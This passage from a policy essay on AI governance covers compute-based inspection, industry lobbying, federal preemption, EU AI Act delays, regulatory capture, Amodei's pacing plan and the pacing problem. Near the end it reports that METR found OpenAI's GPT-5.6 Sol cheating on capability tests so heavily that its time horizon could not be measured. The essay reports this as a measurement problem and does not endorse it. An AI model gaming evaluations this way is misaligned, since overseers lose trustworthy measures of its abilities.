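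Critics reply that the number of chips is a poor measure of danger and is getting worse. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has barely changed in decades, whereas developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI, a US research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 64 in four years, so about 4,500 chips could do the work of 290,000. Those chips would use around 7 megawatts and fit in an ordinary commercial data centre.

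An agency could lower its threshold as methods improved. A treaty drafted in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, would monitor any group of more than 16 advanced chips. But inspectors would have to visit universities, hospitals and small companies as well as a few giant sites. They would also miss chips that had already disappeared, and there may be many of these if the estimate of about a million smuggled into China is even roughly right. Inspectors also could do nothing about dangerous models that people had already copied.

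The case for inspection is therefore much stronger for a temporary limit on the largest training runs than for a permanent ban on dangerous models. Even a limit of a few years could be valuable if researchers used the time to make models safer, but the governments involved would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret and profitable buildings.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Members would refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or sell them specialised AI equipment. A government that stayed out would lose trade, so it would have a reason to join even without the threat of punishment by the Security Council. However, a small group of members could do little harm to the United States, which has the largest AI companies and controls much of the chip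 supply.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Epoch AI estimated in the same year that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had identified, and China 15%. An inspection agreement between those two governments would therefore cover most of the largest sites even if no other country signed it, and an agreement without them would cover very few.

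## How developers and governments push back

The United States could reject international control of AI partly because any inspection agency would need access to American companies and chips. Many other overseers also need something from those they oversee. A developer can use that need to weaken or delay a rule. Governments can go further and take away another overseer's powers.

### Information, products, staff and tools

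Regulators often learn what a technology can do from the company that built it, and they can do little about a problem they hear of months late. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later, although it had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its testing. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and disclosed the pause in an essay on 30 November.

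Companies can also demand information from their critics. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, some of which had campaigned for California's AI law. The company said it wanted to know whether its rival Elon Musk was behind them. Answering a subpoena is expensive for a charity with a handful of staff, whatever the motive.

Apple, like Meta, has withheld a product from the EU. When it launched live translation through its AirPods earphones in September 2025, it excluded EU users and blamed a competition law that makes it open some features to rival devices. It also asked the European Commission to repeal the law. The Commission refused, and Apple brought the feature to the EU about three months later.

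Threats to leave a rich market are usually hard to believe. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year in a country, and a new rule there would cost it $50 million. Leaving would make no sense if that were the only rule at stake. But if the company expects 20 other countries to copy the rule, accepting it could eventually cost

21 × $50 million = $1.05 billion

a year, and leaving might pay if it frightened the others off.

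Countries without a frontier developer have more to fear. Britain has been assessing what it would lose if American companies cut off their best models, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). The June order against Fable 5 partly prompted the review. Britain has also announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI. Anthropic takes in more than this combined £1.6 billion every two weeks, so the money won't buy Britain a replacement for the American models, though it might make a short interruption less damaging.

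Developers can outbid governments for staff. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had tested. The main federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 that year, while Anthropic was advertising research jobs at more than $300,000 plus shares. Kelly's new job was to spread beneficial uses of AI, and there is no sign that she favoured the company while at the institute. But the pay gap gives government testers a reason to stay on good terms with developers that might hire them.

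Governments also come to rely on the products they are supposed to oversee. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. At $30 per employee per month, an agency with 10,000 staff would have paid $3.6 million for the year. By the time such an offer ends, employees may have built their work around the product. But agencies are less dependent on any one company when several sell similar models. The Pentagon removed Claude from its systems, although it took longer than planned.

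### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying can weaken a law without stopping it. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

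Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the bill, then ran for Congress and attracted the attention of two networks of super PACs. These American groups can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes who funds them. OpenAI's president and investors in the company fund one network, Leading the Future. The other, Public First, wants tighter regulation and has received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

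The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June. Because there was money on both sides and he faced a strong opponent, nobody can say how much the spending contributed to his defeat. Its main effect may have been to show other legislators what could happen to them if they wrote an AI bill. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

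Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million left. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance experts told him the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Voters were angry about data centres and the threat to jobs.

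The results in November were poor for the industry. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says opposition to data centres helped shape key races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. That count is better evidence about cryptocurrency groups than AI groups, because cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the combined $250 million.

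Super PACs' own figures can make them look stronger than they are. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, advertised wins in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, and ten of 18 competitive races. Much of a super PAC's power comes from legislators' fear of it, so it gains by spending small sums on candidates who would have won anyway.

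### Washington against the states

States have passed most of the binding AI rules in the United States, and the federal government has spent much of the past two years trying to override them. The attempt began in Congress in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Large technology companies supported the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

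President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but a president's order only instructs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, therefore relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to federal broadband money not needed for building networks.

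Colorado was the main target. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its 2024 law on AI that makes important decisions about people. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one that mostly requires companies to disclose when they use such systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the change removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but the governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once.

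In July, the Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy statement under which federal consumer law would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission lacked the authority to do this. No court had settled the question by late November.

In June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, frontier developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

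The same two representatives' FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed making the federal law a floor, so that a state law would survive if it protected people better. Courts might struggle to apply that test. A state law that required reports within 24 hours, but only for fatal incidents, would be stricter than a federal law in one way and weaker in another.

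As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which makes a broad override less likely, but any federal law that protects state AI laws would need Trump's signature or enough votes to defeat his veto.

### The EU's postponement

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission blamed late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. It also wanted to make European businesses more competitive, and estimated that its wider package of changes to digital law would save companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

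Critics point to lobbying instead. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission's spokesman said there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one four and a half months later. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group estimated that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions. Trump had also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

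If late standards were the only reason for the delay, the Commission should have delayed only the duties that needed standards, whereas if pressure were the only reason, the companies should have got most of what they asked for. They had also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, but those rules took effect on time in August 2025, with a code of practice to explain them, which supports the Commission's explanation that the standards were late.

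But the Commission's proposal also softened duties that companies could meet without technical standards. Governments would have encouraged companies to train their staff about AI, instead of the law requiring it, and companies would no longer have had to register some systems that they themselves had judged not to be high-risk. Late standards cannot explain those changes. The best explanation is that the missing standards made some delay hard to avoid, and that companies and a Commission already keen on deregulation used the opportunity to ask for more than a delay.

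### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its standard form in his 1971 essay *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that industries often want regulation because the state can pay them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Politicians supply these favours in return for votes and money. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

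The public usually loses this contest because each person has little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each. No consumer will spend an afternoon writing to a legislator to save $1, but each company would pay almost $20 million to keep the rule. Five companies can also organise more easily than 100 million consumers.

A regulator can talk to companies without being captured by them. In ordinary consultation, it hears from both the companies and their critics, and publishes the reasons for its decision. Employing the same kind of people as the companies is also weak evidence of capture, because someone who has never trained a large model may not know what to ask about one.

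A regulator's decisions are better evidence of capture. One sign is a regulator that repeatedly overrules its own scientists, always in the industry's favour. Another is a rule that raises established companies' profits and shuts out newcomers while doing little for safety. Researchers can also look at what officials did before they moved to private firms. The prospect of such a move can make officials more lenient at one agency and tougher at another. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers who left the US financial regulator for private firms had mostly been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show off their skill.

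### Are the testing institutes captured?

The testing institutes depend on developers' consent, which gives them a motive to be gentle. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) argues that bodies watching for AI outside human control should be independent of frontier developers, and that steady funding from outside the industry would help more than any other structural change. The British institute already has public funding, so its weak point is access.

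Stigler's theory fits these institutes badly, because they have few favours to give. They cannot block a rival's product or fix a price. A good test result might help a company's sales, but the institutes publish too little for it to help much. The British institute doesn't seem to act as if it were captured either. Its directors told the prime minister that AI companies' safety methods had serious limitations, which was unlikely to help those companies' sales.

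The institute tests open-weight models without anyone's permission, so a researcher could check for softened findings by comparing its reports on those models with its reports on closed models of similar ability. If it described the same flaw more mildly when it needed the developer's consent, that would be good evidence of capture. Comparing drafts from before and after a company commented on them would give stronger evidence. Until somebody does this, it is fairest to say that the institutes depend on developers, which makes capture possible but does not show that it has happened.

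### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

The other dispute is about companies that ask for regulation. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a possible US law with five elements. Parekh summarises the details:

- Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
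- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models and could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank examiners do.
- A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
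- An agency could stop models that passed set levels of ability without matching safeguards.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and believes developers can build it safely. He wants the slowdown written into law so that it binds every company. Anthropic has adopted its own wait, but Parekh notes that it lasts only 14 days. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

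David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, whereas companies that build many small specialised models could not. He had made a similar charge in August, when he predicted long queues for approval and an advantage for China. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability to discipline developers. Noah (2026) supports regulation but shares the worry about capture, and in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

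Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, which is running at $68 billion a year based on its latest quarter, and 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million a year. But a law can exempt the start-up. The main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. With that threshold, the smallest company covered would spend 4% of its revenue and the start-up would spend nothing. Amodei made this reply in August, when he said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones.

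The argument therefore depends heavily on where the law sets its threshold. In October Sacks criticised what he called an "Anthropic-written" bill that treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he repeated the objection after Amodei's essay, saying that leading models now use about 100 times as much computing.

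This is his strongest point. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million hours

to reach the threshold. At $2 an hour for each chip, the training would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. A limit based on computing alone would catch more of them each year as chips got cheaper. Small models can be dangerous too, as VandeHei and Allen point out, but a company worried mainly about the frontier could accept a higher threshold or add a revenue test. If Anthropic resisted both, Sacks's charge would look much more convincing.

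Other parts of Amodei's plan are an odd way to seek protection, because a company that wanted it would normally ask for a single weak national rule and immunity from lawsuits. A waiting period most disadvantages the company with the best model. A rival four months behind could close three months of the gap during a 90-day wait that did not apply to it. Amodei also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm. He wants federal law to mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed, although Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had accepted an override of state law on the safety functions that a federal law covered.

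Investors seemed untroubled, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. They might have thought that the plan would protect the company's profits, that Congress would never pass it, or that a more careful company was less likely to cause a disaster.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture whenever it supports regulation. His sincerity is hard to test and matters less than the text of a bill. Even an honest company can propose a rule that suits it, because it knows its own costs better than its rivals'. Sacks also has interests at stake, as a venture capitalist who invests in start-ups.

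### Rules that companies opposed and lost

Stigler's theory does not easily explain laws that an industry fought. In 1978, less than a decade after he used airlines as an example, Congress abolished most controls on their routes and fares, although most of the big airlines wanted to keep them, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984. American carmakers resisted compulsory airbags for some 20 years and lost in 1991, when Congress required them in all new cars.

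Technology companies have lost too. The 99–1 vote in the Senate went against most of the largest ones, and California passed SB 53 in 2025 over objections from Meta, OpenAI and investors, though Anthropic supported it. In 2024 many of the same opponents helped persuade California's governor to veto a stronger bill, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 contains neither provision, so the companies got most of what they wanted in its contents even though they failed to stop it.

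The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies win most often when voters are not paying attention. The AI cases mostly fit this pattern. Super PAC spending did badly in an election where voters were angry about data centres, while New York's fines fell by nine-tenths in negotiations that few voters followed.

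## Whether technology moves too fast for oversight

A regulator that withstands this pressure may still act too late. The usual explanation is the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the rules and institutions meant to govern it. Some people conclude that governments should restrict new technologies early, while others conclude that rules bound to be out of date do more harm than good.

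### The argument

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

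Gary Marchant, an American law professor, tried to explain why institutions fall behind. In a 2011 book on the pacing problem that he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, he argued that many laws assume technology will stay as it is, and that legislatures, agencies and courts are themselves getting slower at adjusting. Together, Collingridge's and Marchant's work supports an argument with four premises:

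1. A technology's capabilities change within months.
2. Rules take years.
3. An organisation has leverage only if its rules and knowledge fit the technology in use.
4. Change becomes costlier once a technology is entrenched, meaning that people have come to depend on it.

The conclusion that oversight arrives too late also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody can predict the change. A legislature that knew in 2023 what AI models would do in 2026 could have written suitable rules in time, even if it worked slowly.

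In some fields, capabilities take years to change. A company needs years to build a reactor or complete drug trials, so regulators have plenty of warning. Even AI spreads more slowly when it has to be built into robots. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) points out that companies have to pay for the robots, certify their safety and fit them into each site.

### How fast AI changes

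ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, but frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, so scores also depend on how testers connect a model to the puzzles.

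AI capabilities can change within months, but a puzzle score is a poor guide to danger, because a model could get much better at puzzles without becoming any more useful to someone trying to grow a virus. Tests of hacking are closer to a real risk. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. But the simulated networks, unlike a well-run company's, had nobody defending them.

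Progress is also uneven. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests in November, adding some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing an evaluation for METR to use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models have improved more in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Hacking is similarly easy to check, because an attack either gets into a system or fails. Models may therefore improve fastest at one of the abilities that worry governments most.

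Fast change can still be predictable. In early 2025 a team of AI security researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers the forecast largely right and says that recent models' abilities fit long-term trends. This is compatible with the jumps AISI saw, since steady doubling produces ever larger steps. But the forecast did not cover what harm a score implies, which legislators need to know. Epoch AI recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, partly because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data.

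### Three years of doubling

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every d months. A rule that takes 36 months to make then applies to systems that score

2^(36/d)

times as high as the ones its authors knew.

METR's measure is the best known. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model's chance of success falls to 50%. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. Newsroom America gives its doubling time as four months, so the multiple is

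2^(36/4) = 2⁹ = 512

The projected growth is very sensitive to the doubling time, d. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over three years, these rates would multiply the time horizon by about 48, 330 and 5,000 respectively.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon describes the difficulty of self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, which are "cleaner" than most paid work. A 512-fold increase in the horizon does not mean that models can work alone for 512 times as long, or that they will be 512 times as dangerous or as hard to regulate. Equal multiples also do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models and found that extending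 the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

AI's time horizons may be far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026) compared benchmark estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside those companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had to convert a general benchmark index into METR's hours, which adds error, but the gap is large enough that some of it is probably real. The gap is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker who can keep trying may not need a tool that works 80% of the time.

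The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the estimates of how long people need could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

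It is still not safe to project the trend three years ahead. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Three more years of the trend would multiply that by 512, giving 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR could not have used the test to check such a claim.

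### How long rules take

The table compares four responses to AI. Liu suggests that a government has responded only when it does something substantive, such as changing an enforceable duty or opening a formal review, and that public statements and early consultations do not count.

| Response | Start | End | Time taken | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Commission can enforce them, August 2026 | 63 months | New law |
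| California's SB 53 | Introduction of the bill, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 months | New law |
| China's rules on generative AI | Publication of the draft, April 2023 | In force, August 2023 | 4 months | Agency rules under existing laws |
| US export order on Fable 5 | Release of the model, 9 June 2026 | Anthropic receives the order, 12 June 2026 | 3 days | Existing export-control law |

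The comparison is rough because the starting points differ. From a common starting point, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, China took less than nine months to bring its rules into force, and the EU took 44 months to be able to enforce its own.

The two fastest responses relied on powers that officials already had. Chinese agencies used earlier laws on cybersecurity and data, and the US Department of Commerce used a 2018 act. California also had a head start, because its legislature had debated a stronger bill in 2024. An official with a suitable power can therefore act within days, although rules take years when a legislature starts from nothing.

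The EU's 63-month figure overstates the delay in one way, because companies often adjust before a law takes full effect. The first 26 companies signed the code of practice about a year before the Commission could fine them. But the wait is longer for stand-alone high-risk systems, whose rules apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

### Rules that name no technology

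The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as ranking job applicants, and contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were debating the proposal, and they had to add such duties.

A number in a law, such as California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, can go out of date as well. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, it falls over three years by a factor of

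2^(36/8) ≈ 23

A developer could then match a model at today's threshold with a 23rd of the computing and avoid the law's duties. That 23-fold gap is serious, but far smaller than a 512-fold one. How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on what it measures.

Laws that don't name a specific technology avoid the problem of technology outpacing oversight. In 1932, an American court blamed tugboat owners for having no working radios under the general duty to take care, without needing a statute about radios. The states suing OpenAI rely on consumer law and public nuisance, both much older than chatbots. Drug companies have to prove that a new medicine is safe, whatever molecule it contains.

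Many governments depend on older or more general law of this kind. Schwab and colleagues found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in the twenty jurisdictions they studied do not define general-purpose AI, and four in five of the bodies they mapped have mandates that predate it. But the duties mostly fall on businesses that use or distribute AI models, and rarely on the developers. Prohibitions on what people do with a system also outnumber prohibitions on what the system can do by nearly four to one, so enforcers usually have to wait for harm before they can act.

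General duties also leave judges and inspectors to keep up with the technology. A judge has to decide what a careful AI developer would have done, and an inspector has to recognise an alarming test result. Even specialists struggle with this. METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had actually been timed on only five of the 31. By May METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for a single evaluation, and it does not test every important model.

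An organisation can therefore have leverage under rules that don't mention the technology, but this is much harder without up-to-date knowledge of it, because somebody has to show that a developer broke the general duty.

### Entrenchment and recall

Leaded petrol was one of Collingridge's examples of entrenchment. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, carmakers designed engines for it, and the country did not fully remove it from road fuel until 1996. A lack of information explains only part of the delay. Several refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, and medical scientists soon warned about the exhaust, but a government committee concluded in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban.

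Governments can sometimes remove an entrenched technology fairly quickly. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and rich countries had almost ended it by 1996. Chemical companies had developed substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigerators.

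How easily a government can withdraw an AI model depends on where the model runs. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours because it controlled the servers. Withdrawal can still be disruptive if customers rely on the model. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from its systems, so users may need months to stop depending on a model that its developer could switch off within hours.

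Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and AISI notes that users can run them on private, unmonitored systems. AISI also lists benefits of open models, including privacy and a dependable product that the supplier cannot change.

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. It based its estimate on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer simulated attacks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

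The lag limits what a government can achieve by restricting one closed model. If the lag held, an order on the day of release would delay wide access to that model's hacking abilities by four to seven months. After that, criminals could use an open model of similar ability, and the order would mostly affect defenders who wanted the closed one. The delay could still be valuable if software companies used it to find and fix flaws.

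The lag could also grow. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the leaps of April 2026, and it treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it tested only a few. The British and American institutes later tested another Chinese open model, Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports. All these results concern hacking. In biology, open models could be closer to closed ones or further behind.

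### Making rules faster or more flexible

A legislature can shorten the years it takes to make rules by setting a goal and letting an agency write the details. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for the most advanced models unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. In California, a state department recommends new definitions each year, but the legislature still has to pass them. The 1987 treaty on CFCs lets its members vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on gases it already covers, without ratifying a new agreement. They have brought forward several deadlines this way.

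Delegation gives more power to officials, whom companies can lobby with little public attention. In the United States, companies also now have a better chance of overturning a rule that extends an old statute to a new technology, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

Legislators can also pass requirements in advance that take effect when a technology reaches a certain capability, which avoids the wait for a new law. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends controlling specific high-risk capabilities instead of entire models. A law might, for example, require stronger protection against theft for any model that can complete a specified simulated attack.

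Triggers need a test that gives a clear result. In June 2026 METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. If a law had set a trigger at 40 hours, the developer's duties would have depended on how METR scored the cheating.

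One solution is to apply the stricter duties unless testing rules out the dangerous ability, as Anthropic did voluntarily with Claude Opus 4. Developers then don't benefit from inconclusive results, though some harmless models will be restricted unnecessarily.

Expiry dates prompt legislators to update rules that no longer fit. Congress has to renew the 1992 law on drug-review fees every five years, and it has used the renewals to change how the FDA works. But a useful law can expire because legislators are busy or divided. In July 2023 Congress let the legal authority for a chemical security programme lapse, and federal inspectors lost the power to enforce anti-terrorism rules at more than 3,000 sites. A compulsory review is safer, because the old rule stays in force until legislators replace it.

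Standing emergency powers can cut a response from years to days. The export order against Fable 5 was fast, but Commerce had no published test for imposing or lifting it. A law written for AI emergencies could specify the evidence officials need for an order, require them to publish their reasons, and limit how long the order lasts. In Britain, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

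### Slowing development

Slowing development is the only one of these remedies that changes the speed of the technology itself. Suppose a compulsory wait like the one Amodei proposes stretched the doubling time from four months to seven. A rule that took three years would then face a multiple of

2^(36/7) ≈ 35

instead of 512. Cutting the time needed to make the rule from 36 months to 18 would reduce the multiple to about 23, so faster rules and slower development can achieve similar things. The seven-month figure is generous to the proposal, because it assumes that a three-month wait stops all useful work. Engineers would in fact carry on with older models.

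Biologists held back some of their riskiest recombinant DNA experiments between 1974 and the Asilomar meeting in 1975. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and many of them relied on the same public funder. AI developers, by contrast, have large revenues at stake and competitors in other countries. If only one of them slows down, the frontier may advance almost as fast. A slowdown by all developers would also delay any benefits of the technology, including new medicines.

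### Acting early on poor information

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text, because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but some researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger, and false alarms can make people slower to believe later warnings.

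Premature rules can do more damage. In 1865 Parliament, worried about heavy steam engines on British roads, limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead of each one with a red flag. Parliament later dropped the flag, but the speed limits remained until 1896, by which time German and French companies were selling light petrol cars.

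A regulator deciding whether to restrict a product before its release can compare two expected losses. Let p be the chance that the product is dangerous, H the harm that early restriction would prevent if it is, and B the benefit that restriction would sacrifice if it is safe. Restriction is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

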